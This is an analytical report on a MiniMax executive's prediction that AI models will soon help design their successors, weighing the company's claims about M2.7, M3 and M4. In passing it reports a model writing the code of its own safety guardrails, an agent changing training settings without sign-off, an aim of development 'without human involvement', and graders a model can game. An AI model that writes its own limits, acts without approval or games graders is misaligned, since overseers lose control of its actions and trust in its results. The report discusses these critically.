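# MiniMax vice president Xue Zizhao's prediction that AI models will help design their successors

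## What Xue Zizhao said, and the background needed to judge it

Xue Zizhao, who also uses the name Mars Xue, is a vice president of MiniMax, a Chinese company that develops large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write, reason and produce computer code. In April 2026 he gave a keynote speech at the Shanghai Forum, an international policy conference that Fudan University co-hosts with the Chey Institute for Advanced Studies. The prediction attributed to him is that within one to two years AI models will autonomously help design their successors, meaning the next versions from the same developer.

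If a model helps build a better model, which then helps more with the next, progress in AI could come to depend less on the number of human researchers and more on the models. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement (RSI), and Xue calls it a "self-recursive" effect. There is some doubt about exactly what he predicted, mostly about the date.

### The speech and its versions

The earliest record is Fudan University's *Shanghai Forum 2026 Calls for Shared Responsibility and AI-Driven Solutions* (2026), which the university published on 28 April with a short paragraph on each keynote. According to its summary of Xue's keynote, once models get beyond "Level 3", a self-recursive cycle begins in which they help "autonomously" to design their successors. Level 3 refers to agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor or a browser. The summary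 doesn't give a date for any of these developments.

On 7 July the Forum published a transcript, *Mars Xue* (2026), with a note that an editor had prepared it from a recording and that Xue had not reviewed it. Xue describes a model that has passed the agent level and become capable of innovation. He says the "first thing this model will do" is join the research and development work on its successor, but again he gives no date. A few sentences later he mentions "one to two years", but as the period over which he expects a similar effect "in other areas". His examples are making PowerPoint slides and the basic skills of office workers.

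| Version | Published | What the model does | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction as it circulates | No original found | Takes part autonomously in designing its successor | Within one to two years |
| Fudan University, summary | 28 April 2026 | Contributes autonomously to the design of its next iteration | Once past Level 3, no date |
| Xue, transcript, on model development | 7 July 2026 | Joins the research on the next generation, with new ideas | On reaching Level 4, no date |
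| Xue, transcript, on office work | 7 July 2026 | Improves quickly through a similar feedback effect | In the next one to two years |

Searches in Chinese and English turned up no press report, panel record or interview from April in which Xue predicts that models will design their successors in "one to two years". *Shanghai Forum 2026* (Zong, 2026), a press report for ShanghaiEye, does not mention him. Someone probably combined the timeframe from the passage on office work with the word "autonomously" from the university's summary. Xue may also have said it in those words elsewhere during the three-day Forum, and the report may be hard to find.

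The transcript contains misheard words, but it probably doesn't misplace the date, because the sentence with the date names office work and the sentences after it continue on that subject. One clear error is the description of MiniMax as a company "focusing on financial model research", where Xue must have meant foundation models, which are large general-purpose models. Readers can check the wording against the video the Forum posted on 8 June, *Mars (Zizhao) Xue, Vice President of MiniMax* (2026). Neither written record gives the day of the speech, but it was likely 24 April, because the university lists Xue among the keynote speakers of the main forum, which opened that day.

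Only the undated version of the prediction is therefore well supported. That version will be hard to score later, because a forecast without a deadline could still come true and so can hardly be marked wrong.

In the transcript, Xue makes a stronger claim than in the version in circulation, because he describes part of the loop as already running. He says that all the leading laboratories, including MiniMax, are already "heavily engaging models" in work on the next version. He adds that coding passed the self-recursive threshold at the end of 2025, and that this is why progress in coding sped up in 2026.

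He bases this on the view that model capability is the only thing driving the industry, and that it rises to a new level every three to six months. A company keeps competitors out, he argues, by producing its next version quickly; money and computing power are not enough, since several technology giants have spent heavily and still have no leading model. He also argues that a more capable model makes the people who build its successor more productive. Past some threshold, the gain is large enough to accelerate development, first in model development, because so much of the work is coding, and then in other online work.

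Xue gives no measurements to support any of these steps. He does not say how much faster coding models improved, or how much of the improvement came from the models' own help rather than from more computing power, data or staff. He also does not mention M2.7, which MiniMax (2026) had described a month earlier as its "first self-evolving model", although it would have been the obvious example.

### The five levels

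The undated version depends on Xue's five-level scale of AI progress, L1 to L5. L1 is chat, meaning casual conversation and answers to simple questions. In his account, ChatGPT was the first product to reach it. L2, which he dates to 2025, is reasoning, where the model works through intermediate steps before it answers. An L3 model is an agent, which makes a plan and delivers a finished result. An L4 model can innovate, and an L5 model can act like the chief executive of a group of companies and run a complex organisation. In April 2026, Xue said, models were quickly approaching L3 in many fields, with coding "very close" to it.

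The scale has the same stages, in the same order, as one from OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had shown its employees five stages: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. Xue presents the scale as part of how MiniMax has thought about AI since its founding and does not mention OpenAI.

Neither he nor the university's summary gives a test for any level, and people at MiniMax seem to apply the levels loosely. GMT8 Press' *MiniMax founder* (2026), a brief news item, reports that the founder, Yan Junjie, said on a 2 March call about the company's results that programming still had a high ceiling and would move from L4 to L5. He expected AI in programming to work like a colleague during 2026 and even to reach the level of innovative discoveries. Seven weeks later, Xue placed coding just short of L3. One may have meant the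 level of today's tools and the other the level they are heading towards. Still, if the founder and the head of capital markets can place the same skill so differently, "when models reach L4" gives little idea of when to expect the change.

In the university's summary, the self-recursive cycle begins above L3, but in the transcript, coding has already crossed the self-recursive threshold while still a little below L3. Both can be true only if Xue uses "self-recursive" for two effects. Models can make human researchers faster, which requires only a good coding tool, and they can come up with ideas of their own, which he thinks requires L4. Much of the disagreement over predictions like this one comes from switching between these meanings.

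### Who is speaking

Xue works with investors as MiniMax's head of capital markets and does not run research. Before joining the company, he led private technology investments at Hillhouse and Silver Lake, including in MiniMax's early financing rounds, according to his Shanghai Forum speaker biography, *Mars/Zizhao Xue*. He is not one of the four people on MiniMax's *Management Team* page, who are Yan, the chief executive and chief technology officer; Yun Yeyi, the chief operating officer; Zhao Pengyu, the head of research for language models; and Zhou Yucong, the head of research for visual models.

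Yan and his colleagues founded MiniMax at the end of 2021 and released its first text model in April 2022, some months before ChatGPT, according to the journalist 范 (2026) in *MiniMax靠什么实现AGI？* ("How will MiniMax achieve AGI?"). The company makes models for text, speech, video and music, and publishes the weights of many of its language models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. Around the time it went public, MiniMax had 385 employees with an average age of 29, and almost three quarters of them worked in research and development, according to Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China’s Premier*. 范 judges that MiniMax's main attraction is price, not the quality of its models, and notes that in September 2026 the six highest-scoring models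 on one widely used index were all foreign.

MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, and its market value peaked at more than 410 billion Hong Kong dollars. By 8 November its value had fallen to 54.9 billion and its share price had dropped from 1,330 to 156 dollars, according to 汤 (2026), *MiniMax创始人罕见访谈* ("A rare interview with MiniMax's founder"). China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) reports that in late May, five weeks after Xue's speech, MiniMax signed an agreement to prepare a second listing on the Chinese mainland to raise more money. Chinese developers then needed public markets to help pay for computing power and training.

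Xue therefore had a reason to make the story attractive, and it suits MiniMax well. If speed of iteration decides which companies survive, and models themselves supply that speed, then a company of a few hundred people can compete with much richer rivals. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that Yan later gave MiniMax's newest model, M4, a score of 50 out of 100 at an event in early December 2026, and said that limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it. This is consistent with Xue's expectation that larger models and more computing power will keep bringing gains, but it suggests that help from models had not freed MiniMax from its dependence on chips.

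None of this makes the prediction false. A head of capital markets at a small company hears what the researchers are doing, and Yan had told investors much the same about programming in March, so Xue was giving the company's view rather than a private hunch. The fall in the share price doesn't count against a claim about research either. But Xue is not a research leader, and where he offers no evidence, his word deserves about as much trust as any listed company's account of its own prospects. Evidence for the prediction has to come from what models have done.

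### How developers make a language model

To "take part in designing" a model could mean many things, because building one involves hundreds of very different decisions. These fall roughly into six areas. Developers work through them in a rough order but often return to earlier ones.

To prepare training data, developers collect text, code and other material, then remove duplicates and junk. They also decide how much of the mix should be code, which languages to include, and how much should be synthetic data, which earlier models write. These choices have a large effect on what the finished model is good at.

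**Architecture** is the layout of the calculation that turns input into output. A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers must decide how much calculation to do for each. MiniMax's M2 series, which includes M2.7, is a "mixture of experts": the model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. The flagship configuration has 229.9 billion weights but uses only 9.8 billion for any one token, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7*. Each token therefore takes very roughly a twenty-third of the calculation it would take in a model of the same size that used all its weights. The full set of weights must still be held in memory, where it takes up some 230 gigabytes at eight bits per weight.

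Another architectural decision concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. In the standard design, the model compares every token with all earlier tokens, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. According to MiniMax's Hong Kong listing document, the text a model can take in at once grew from about 2,048 tokens in OpenAI's GPT-3 to 32,768 in GPT-4. That is 16 times the length and, under standard attention, 256 times the comparisons. Sparse attention reduces this number by comparing each token with only a selection of earlier ones. Chi and Xu write that only about 0.2 per cent of the data enters the calculation in M4. If the figure refers to earlier tokens, a token at the end of a 200,000-token text would be compared with about 400 of them. The hard part is choosing the right 400, and a person or model with a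 good idea for how to do that would be designing in the full sense.

**Pretraining.** In this first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text and other data. For each token $x_t$ in the training text, the model assigns probabilities to everything that could come next, and training lowers the average penalty

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

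where $T$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of one quarter incurs a penalty of about 1.39; at one half the penalty falls to 0.69. After each batch of text, the training program nudges all the weights in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller.

The main decision in pretraining is how to use a fixed amount of compute, meaning the computing power for training, testing and running models. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six arithmetic operations per active weight per token. Doubling the active size of the model therefore takes as much extra compute as doubling the amount of text, and developers have to choose between them. They also set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Since a full run can occupy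 thousands of chips for weeks, they try out ideas on small models first and extrapolate. But an idea that works at small scale may fail at full scale. Testing it properly can use up much of a company's compute, which limits any researcher, human or artificial, no matter how many ideas they have.

**Reinforcement learning (RL).** After pretraining, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a fault in a program, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers choose the tasks, write the graders and decide how many attempts to run. If a grader is poorly written, the model may learn to satisfy it without doing the task. Both RL and making synthetic data require running the model an enormous number of times. Tang points out that making the model cheaper to run therefore leaves more compute for improving it, as well as lowering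 customers' bills.

**Evaluation.** Developers test each candidate model on standard problem sets, on work that resembles what customers do, and for dangerous behaviour. They have to decide what counts as better, how large a difference must be before they believe it, and whether the test questions have leaked into the training data. Evaluation steers the rest of the process because developers keep a design change only if some test shows a gain, which gives whoever picks the tests a good deal of influence over the design.

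**Computing systems.** Models run on chips, the network between them, storage, and software that splits one model across many machines and handles failures. 汤 reports that Yan told an investment podcast that MiniMax already considers how a model will run on different chips when it designs the architecture. With M4, the team went further and redesigned everything from the architecture to the hardware, including using solid-state drives, which normally only store data, directly in the computation. Chi and Xu report that Yan put the gain in overall efficiency at 55 times in two months. A gain of that size suggests that engineering below the level of the model can matter as much as a new idea about how models learn.

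An agent also needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. MiniMax also calls this a harness. Improving the scaffold can make an agent much more useful without changing the model's weights. It is debatable whether a model that rewrites its own scaffold is designing its successor, and some of MiniMax's evidence supports the prediction only if it is.

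### Carrying out, proposing, deciding

In any of these areas a model can participate to three degrees, according to who has the idea and who approves it.

*Carrying out* means running work that people planned. Suppose a researcher wants to know which of forty learning rates best suits a new architecture. The model starts forty short training runs, restarts any that crash and tabulates the results. It may do this overnight without help, more reliably than a junior engineer would, and may even pick the best rate. But it hasn't designed anything, because the researcher came up with the question and the list of options.

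*Proposing* means coming up with a design change that people then adopt. Suppose the model finds in the records of those runs that some layers hardly use distant text. It suggests sparse attention for those layers only, an option nobody had asked about. The researchers test the suggestion, find that it still works at larger scale, and build it into the successor.

*Deciding* means adopting a design change without people's approval. For example, halfway through pretraining, the model might raise the share of code in the data without anyone signing off on the change. This would still count as deciding if the company had permitted a whole class of changes in advance, within limits, because nobody approves the particular change.

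If carrying out the work is enough to count as helping to design a successor, then by Xue's own account his prediction was already true when he made it, because the leading laboratories were already using models heavily in work on their successors. The only open question would be how much of the labour the models do.

Proposing fits the transcript best, because Xue compares the L4 model to human researchers and engineers and says that it "can have new ideas in R&D". On this reading, the prediction could turn out wrong. If the doubtful date is right, the period will end between late April 2027 and late April 2028, and less than eight months of it had passed by early December 2026. However, a model would have "taken part" if researchers adopted a single suggestion from it, even if people made the other several hundred decisions. Xue doesn't say how many of the important ideas will come from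 models, which readers would need to know to judge whether AI development is changing in kind.

The argument that Xue predicted models will make the decisions rests on the word "autonomously", which appears in the university's summary but not in the transcript. The word could mean that nobody tells the model each step, which would also be true of a model that only carries out or proposes work, or it could mean that nobody has to approve the result. Xue does not discuss approval. He compares the models to researchers and engineers, who also have plenty of ideas but normally need permission before their company commits its chips to one.

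## MiniMax's case: the work its models have done on their own development

The closest thing there is to evidence for Xue's prediction is MiniMax's account of M2.7, which it released on 18 March 2026, a month before his speech. MiniMax said the model had taken part in its own development, which it calls self-evolution. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's technical report, covers the same work in more detail, and MiniMax's statements around the release of M4 in December add a little about later models. Nearly all of this is the company's own account of experiments on its own machines, and nobody outside can rerun the most interesting ones. The Decoder's headline, *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*, goes about as far as an outside reader could.

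### The argument

The company's argument starts with how researchers spend their time. In MiniMax's example of an RL experiment, somebody has to come up with the idea, read earlier work, move data into place, start the run, watch it, read the logs when it breaks, fix the code and start again. Most of these steps are programming or close to it, and by March M2.7 was nearly as good at programming as its best foreign rivals. It solved 56.2 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a set of repairs to real software, against 57.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A better model can take over more of the steps, so the researchers get through more experiments and the next model comes sooner. That model then does the same job better in the same scaffold, without anyone hiring or training new staff.

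The help could also save compute, which is scarcer at MiniMax than labour. A training run that crashes overnight leaves its chips idle until somebody notices, and an agent that reads the log and restarts the run saves those hours. In *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧* ("Two days of testing: a few words on MiniMax M4"), the blogger 有机大橘子 (2026) relays a statement by Anthropic's chief scientist that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train. The blogger reads this as a sign that AI's help in research now substitutes for compute. That may be so, but better training methods devised by people would also lower the figure.

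In the M2.7 announcement, MiniMax predicts a gradual move to "full autonomy", in which models coordinate data, training, evaluation and other parts of development "without human involvement". It gives no date for this. The models would then be making the decisions, which goes well beyond anything in the transcript of Xue's speech.

If the argument is right, each new model should do a larger share of the development work than the one before, and this help should make successors arrive sooner or perform better than they otherwise would. MiniMax's record provides some evidence on both points, but less than the company's language suggests.

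### The research agent

The research agent is M2.7 running in a scaffold that connects it to the company's data, training machines and code. MiniMax describes how its RL team works with the agent on an ordinary day.

A researcher discusses an idea for an experiment with the agent. The agent looks up the literature, follows a specification set by the team, prepares the data and launches the runs. It monitors the measurements during the runs, and when something looks wrong, it reads the logs on its own, finds the fault and changes the code. It then submits the change for inclusion in the shared code and runs a quick test for obvious breakage. MiniMax says this work could once have needed several researchers from different teams, and that people now step in only for "critical decisions and discussions". The technical report describes a similar division of work. People plan the experiment and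 make the major decisions about what to do next in reviews, while the agent may continue the analysis by itself within set limits.

An agent that works like this has to remember what it has already ruled out, especially when debugging a training run, where most of the work is rejecting guesses. The M2 models keep the reasoning from their earlier steps in their context, as well as the results. In *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, the machine-learning writer Raschka considers this sensible, because long agent tasks produce many partial conclusions and rejected guesses that would take a lot of work to reconstruct after every step. MiniMax also let M2.7 update a permanent memory and write dozens of "skills", instructions that the agent loads for particular kinds of task.

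MiniMax says in its announcement that M2.7 "is capable of" handling 30 to 50 per cent of the workflow, and in its technical report that the model actually absorbs 30 to 50 per cent of the daily workload. It doesn't explain in either document how it measured the share, and the result could depend heavily on the method. Suppose an experiment has eight steps and the agent does four of them: it launches the runs, watches them, reads the logs and tabulates the results. The agent does half the work if MiniMax counts steps, but only a tenth if it counts time and those four steps used to take a researcher four hours of a forty-hour week.

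MiniMax doesn't give the same figure for M2.5, the previous public model, either. A rise from, say, 15 per cent under M2.5 to 40 per cent under M2.7 would be good evidence that a better model takes over more of the work, which is the first link in the company's argument. A figure for one model can't show that. It also can't show how much faster the research went, because that depends on what the researchers did with the time they saved and whether they were waiting for chips anyway.

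An internal version of M2.7 wrote the scaffold, which the technical report says contains zero human-written code. This took substantial engineering, since the scaffold has to handle data, training environments, long-term memory and the sharing of work between teams. People chose those functions, so the model may have written all the code while contributing few of the ideas. The scaffold also contains the evaluation tools and what MiniMax calls safety guardrails. If "zero" is literal, M2.7 wrote the code that limits what it may do. The company's safeguard is then whatever review people gave that code, and MiniMax doesn't describe that review.

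The agent mostly implements the researcher's idea to the team's specification, as a good junior engineer would. But it may do more than this, because the announcement says it also identifies and configures "subtle yet key changes", which the technical report describes as "adjusting configurations" in the training loop. This could mean raising a memory limit so that a run stops crashing, which would still be implementation. But if the agent alters the learning rate or the mix of tasks and nobody approves each change, then M2.7 has been deciding small parts of a model's design. MiniMax gives no worked example to show which kind of change it means.

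### The loop of a hundred rounds

In another experiment the company left M2.7 alone for longer. It asked M2.7 to improve how well a model (it doesn't say which) wrote programs inside an internal scaffold, and M2.7 then ran more than 100 rounds without a person stepping in. In each round it

1. analysed the records of failed attempts,
2. planned a change,
3. altered the scaffold's code,
4. ran the evaluation,
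5. compared the result with the earlier one, and
6. kept the change or reverted it.

According to MiniMax, M2.7 searched systematically for the best sampling settings, wrote more specific guidelines for how the model should do its work, and added loop detection, which identifies when an agent keeps repeating itself. Performance on internal tests rose by 30 per cent.

Sampling settings govern how a program picks the next token from the model's output. The model gives each candidate token $i$ a score $z_i$, and in the usual form the program converts the scores to probabilities by

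$$p_i \propto \exp\left(\frac{z_i - f\,c_i - q\,[c_i > 0]}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of times the token has already appeared, and the bracket equals 1 if it has appeared and 0 if it hasn't. The frequency penalty $f$ and the presence penalty $q$ discourage repetition, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the program favours the top-scoring token. If two tokens that haven't appeared yet score 2 and 1, the program picks the higher-scoring one 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 per cent at 0.5. Good values depend on the task. A penalty that makes prose less monotonous can harm code, where the same variable names have to recur.

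All three settings are outside the model, whose weights produce the scores $z_i$. The guidelines and the loop detector are also parts of the scaffold. The loop did not change the model's weights, architecture or training data. It made an existing model more useful, and would count as work on a successor only if a new scaffold around old weights counts as a new version. In the technical report, MiniMax makes the more modest connection that the model can improve the infrastructure that shapes its later iterations. This is reasonable, since the same kind of scaffold runs the research agent.

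The 30 per cent gain is hard to interpret. If the model solved 40 out of 100 tasks before the loop, it could have solved 52 afterwards, or 70 if MiniMax meant percentage points. The company doesn't give the starting score or the number of tasks.

MiniMax also doesn't say whether it checked the result on tasks that the loop had never used, which matters in any search that keeps whatever scores best. If a test had 200 tasks and the scaffold's true success rate was 50 per cent, the measured score would vary by about 3.5 percentage points between runs by chance. If the loop then tried 100 changes that did nothing, the best of the 100 scores would on average be about nine points above the true rate, which would look like an 18 per cent improvement. MiniMax's tests may have been large enough, or its checks careful enough, to avoid this. The changes it names are plausible, so some of the gain is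 probably real.

MiniMax also reports no comparison without M2.7. A short script that tries combinations in turn could have found the sampling settings, and engineers used such searches long before language models existed. The guidelines and the loop detector are different, because coming up with them requires reading the failures and seeing what they have in common. Even so, an engineer with a week and the same 100 evaluations might have done as well or better.

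Of the work MiniMax has published on M2.7, this experiment shows the model with the most freedom. People set the goal, and the model did the rest, including proposing changes and deciding which to keep. But its mistakes were easy to undo. A bad change to a scaffold wastes only one evaluation, and the model reverts it in the next round.

The same report gives an example of why the method doesn't carry over easily to the model itself. Before settling on M2's architecture, MiniMax's researchers tried a form of attention that needed less computation because many of the layers limited each token's attention to a window of recent text. This design did as well as full attention on two standard tests, scoring 85.6 against 85.5 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 60.3 for both on a set of mathematics problems. It did much worse on long texts. It scored 72 against full attention's 90 on a test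 that asks for the most common words in a text of 128,000 tokens, and 27.2 against 44.8 on translating out of English with the help of a grammar book. An unattended loop that used only the first two tests to evaluate the change would have kept it, and the successor would have been worse at the long agent tasks that MiniMax builds its models for.

MiniMax had made a similar mistake before. An earlier model with a hybrid attention design looked fine on standard tests but turned out to have clear deficits in multi-step reasoning at larger scale. The researchers then built substitute measures to catch such problems early, but describe the link between those measures and real performance as fragile.

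The other obstacle is the amount of training each test requires. The researchers tested these designs by continuing pretraining for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. M2's entire pretraining used 29.2 trillion, so a hundred rounds at one trillion tokens each would have taken more than three times as much text, and about three times as much compute, as making M2.

### The machine-learning competitions

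The technical report calls a third result, on MLE Bench Lite, the "most direct evidence" for self-evolution. MLE Bench Lite is a set of 22 machine-learning competitions that OpenAI assembled from past public contests. In each, the entrant has to train a small model on a given data set to make good predictions, and wins a medal if it would have placed high enough among the people in the original contest. Each competition can be run on a single Nvidia A30, a modest data-centre chip.

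MiniMax gave M2.7 a simple scaffold, a command line and web search, and 24 hours for each competition. After every round the agent wrote a memory file, criticised its own result and used the criticism to choose what to try next. MiniMax ran the full set of competitions three times. The best run won nine gold medals, five silver and one bronze, and the average medal rate across the three runs was 66.6 per cent.

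| Model | Medal rate | Medals in 66 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.7% | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.7% | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2% | 47 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 66.6% | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.6% | 44 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 51.5% | 34 |

The rates come from the technical report, and the medal counts are calculated from them, assuming three runs per model. In its announcement, MiniMax ranked M2.7 behind only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but it left out Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's smaller model, which also did better than M2.7. Gaps of three or four medals out of 66 may be due to chance, but the ten-medal gap between M2.5 and M2.7 is less likely to be.

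M2.7 did the whole job here, from the first look at the data to the final entry, and nobody told it what to try. A model would need that skill to propose design changes. But M2.7 designed small prediction models for a contest, not a successor, so the result doesn't count as carrying out, proposing or deciding on changes to a successor. The result also doesn't point to anything particular to MiniMax, whose model tied with one rival and lost to three others in the same scaffold.

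The 66 attempts add up to 1,584 hours on one chip, far less computing than it takes to train a language model. MiniMax trains on clusters of 10,000 accelerators, according to *Forge V2.0* (2026), its account of the RL system behind M4. A cluster that size gets through 1,584 chip-hours in under ten minutes. Web access also makes the results harder to interpret, because people have published solutions to many past contests, and MiniMax's description of the set-up doesn't mention blocking them.

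MiniMax also reports that M2.7's medal rate climbed steadily over the 24 hours, and takes this as a sign that the agent was building on its own feedback. Some of the climb would have happened without that feedback, because the scoring uses the attempt that did best on a validation set (data held back for checking), and the best of twenty attempts is rarely worse than the best of five. Showing that the memory and self-criticism helped would require running the agent for the same 24 hours without them.

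M2.7 had a medal rate of 66.6 per cent, compared with 51.5 for M2.5 and 40 for the original M2. In the introduction to its technical report, MiniMax credits self-evolution with part of gains like these. In its discussion of individual test results, it attributes the steepest improvements to new kinds of task in the training data, including machine-learning engineering. The two explanations could both be true, but the second is specific and fits the pattern of results, because scores hardly changed where there was little new data, as on SWE-bench Pro, where M2.7 beat M2.5 by 0.8 points.

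Training data may be where MiniMax's models most influenced their successors, although the company describes little of this work as self-evolution. To turn public code changes into training tasks for the M2 series, agents built a working software environment for each change, revising it until it ran. A model checked that each task's description matched its tests and filled in what was missing. Those tasks then shaped the next model's weights, which the 100-round loop never did. People designed the whole process and the models carried it out, but the models' mistakes and habits could pass into a successor through the tasks.

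### M3

M3, released in June 2026, was M2.7's first full successor and should have been good evidence for the argument. In March MiniMax had written that the research agent, under researchers' guidance, "drives the iteration cycle that produces the next generation of models". MiniMax presented M3 as a frontier model for coding and agent work, with a new sparse attention design, a context of up to a million tokens and support for images as well as text.

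M3 was a disappointment. 凤凰网科技's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事”* (2026), a report on a talk by the founder, Yan Junjie, on 6 December, treats M3 as a setback the company had to recover from. Later tests support his account. According to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026), a news item on M4's first independent results, M3 scores 19 on the index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It solves only 2 per cent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1, where an agent has to work through a computer's command line. The index changes from version to version, so the 19 can't be compared with older scores for M2.7, and it doesn't show that M3 was worse than its predecessor.

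Yan blamed the way the company was organised. He said only one department worked on the language model while MiniMax was developing M3, and the company later concluded that a maker of large models should put everybody on it. He didn't blame the research agent, and there is no sign that it did any harm. M3 also introduced many changes at once, including a new attention design, and MiniMax had run into trouble with that kind of change before. Even if the agent launched runs and fixed code perfectly, it could have helped the team build the wrong model faster.

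That is still awkward for the argument, because having a self-evolving model, as MiniMax understood the term in March, did not protect the company from a poor successor in June. The problems came from choices of direction and staffing that the model had no part in. The release dates alone don't suggest that the process was accelerating either, since about three months passed between M2.7 and M3, and between five and six months from M3 to M4. The two intervals aren't a fair test of speed, though, because M4 was a far bigger step and Yan says its design began a year before the talk.

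### M4

MiniMax released M4 on 3 December 2026. M4 scores 47 points on the index, as Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* also shows, compared with 19 for M3 on the same version. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, M4 scores 56 per cent and M3 scores 2 per cent. 有机大橘子 counts eleven models above M4 on the index, all closed. In one of the company's demonstrations, M4 started from an empty folder, worked for 24 hours, made more than 4,000 tool calls and produced a desktop web browser of some 120,000 lines of code. A model that can do this can evidently do much of the engineering in a research programme.

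MiniMax wrote in its M4 announcement that the model is at the frontier of Chinese and open-source models on most of the tasks the company looked at. It listed RSI among those tasks, between domain knowledge and chip design, without defining it. Whatever the tests contain, they measure only what the finished M4 can do, so they can't show what earlier models did to help develop it. The comparison also leaves out closed American models.

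Another MiniMax statement bears more directly on the prediction. 凤凰网科技 reports the company as saying that early versions of the model were deeply involved in research on M4's post-training, meaning all the training after pretraining. They worked on building data, successive rounds of RL, making the infrastructure more efficient and monitoring training. About 15 per cent of the compute for post-training research went into having models work on themselves and on later versions.

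This is better evidence than the 30 to 50 per cent figure for M2.7, because MiniMax was short of chips, and any time they spent running a model as a research assistant was time they couldn't spend on training. A company in that position wouldn't give up 15 per cent of its post-training compute just for publicity, so its researchers presumably found the help worth having. MiniMax says that RL and evaluation took 30 to 40 per cent of its total research compute. If that is roughly what it means by post-training, the models' work on models took a smaller share of the total, about 5 or 6 per cent.

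The figure measures only what MiniMax put in, though, not the results. Part of it probably comes from having models write and check training material, which developers did well before anyone spoke of self-evolution. The models could have done all four kinds of work on the list by carrying out people's ideas, without proposing any of their own. "Rounds of RL" might include a model suggesting a new reward and the team adopting it, which would be the first clear case of a model proposing something in MiniMax's record, but the company describes no such suggestion.

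A summary of the M4 technical report in 雷峰网's *中国模型的大规模 RL 终于跑通了* ("Large-scale RL finally works for a Chinese model") describes how MiniMax produced M4's training tasks. Every task has a goal, an environment to work in and a verifier that checks the result. In an automatic process, an author builds the task, a solver attempts it independently, and a reviewer looks for verifiers that are too lax, verifiers that reject valid solutions, and loopholes that a model could exploit. The system can also add tasks where the current model is weak and identify patterns of failure in real use. Models probably fill these roles. If so, they choose some of what their successor learns, under rules set by people who don't make each choice. That is a step towards models deciding how their successors are designed, although one training task among a huge number is hardly a design change.

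M4 also learned more directly from other models, in a process that is easy to confuse with self-evolution. MiniMax trained 28 specialist models from the same starting point, each on its own kind of task, and then merged them into a single general model. During merging, the general model made its own attempts at tasks, and the specialist in the relevant field graded each token. The specialists did not help design the general model, and people came up with the training method.

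M4's best example of a design change in the full sense is its attention mechanism. According to 雷峰网, the previous version selected 16 blocks of 128 earlier tokens for each token to attend to, while the new one selects 128 blocks of 16. The total is 2,048 tokens either way, so the comparison takes no more computation, but the selection is much finer. That total is about 0.2 per cent of a million-token context, which accounts for the figure Chi and Xu reported. Because the number is fixed, it is about 1 per cent at the end of a 200,000-token text. MiniMax also made the attention heads share stored data, which cut the memory needed per token to a quarter, and moved most of that data from the chips' scarce fast memory to solid-state drives.

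Xue expects an L4 model to suggest changes like these. In describing the new mechanism, MiniMax writes "we" throughout and doesn't credit a model with any part of it. Companies tend to write "we" whatever tools they used, so this doesn't prove that people came up with all the ideas. But MiniMax had been advertising self-evolution since March, so if a model had come up with the finer blocks, the company would have had good reason to say so.

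Too much else changed between M3 and M4 to tell how much of the 28-point gain came from models' help. M4 has 66 billion active weights, compared with 9.8 billion in the M2 series, so by the rule of thumb for pretraining it needs nearly seven times as much computation per token. MiniMax used a fifth as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Yan said in his talk that the company had rebuilt about 80 per cent of its infrastructure over the past year, including its clusters, its storage and the sandboxes in which agents practise, and that everyone had worked towards a single goal for the last five months. In the Forge V2.0 post, MiniMax calls large-scale RL the "core engine" of the improvement. According to 凤凰网科技, Yan himself attributed it to the company becoming clear about its aim. He also spoke of a flywheel that turns very fast, but he said it is set going by letting human experts in different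 professions work on the model itself, where before they had only supplied data and tests.

Yan thought M4 was probably the best model in China. His 50 out of 100 was by the company's internal standards, on a scale he didn't explain. In 凤凰网科技's account, he mentions limited computing power, an immature architecture, incomplete systems and a lack of good data. A research assistant that runs around the clock can help with the last three, but it can help with the chip shortage only by making better use of existing chips. MiniMax lists "making the infrastructure more efficient" among the jobs its models did, but gives no example of what the models found.

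Yan does believe in a compounding effect, but one that doesn't require the model to contribute ideas. He said a faster model is the true "friend of time" and can keep extending its lead, because it takes less compute to run and so leaves more for RL. IT之家 reports that Ryan Lee, who heads MiniMax's work with outside developers, said on 5 December that M4.1 was already under way and that the company had found a way to scale RL further. He promised that M4.1 would narrow the gap with Claude Opus 5.5, but not that it would beat it. According to 有机大橘子, MiniMax plans to raise its RL compute from 20 per cent of its pretraining compute to 50 per cent, so at least part of the improvement it expects from the next model will have to come from using more compute.

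## Who expects this sooner, and who expects less of it

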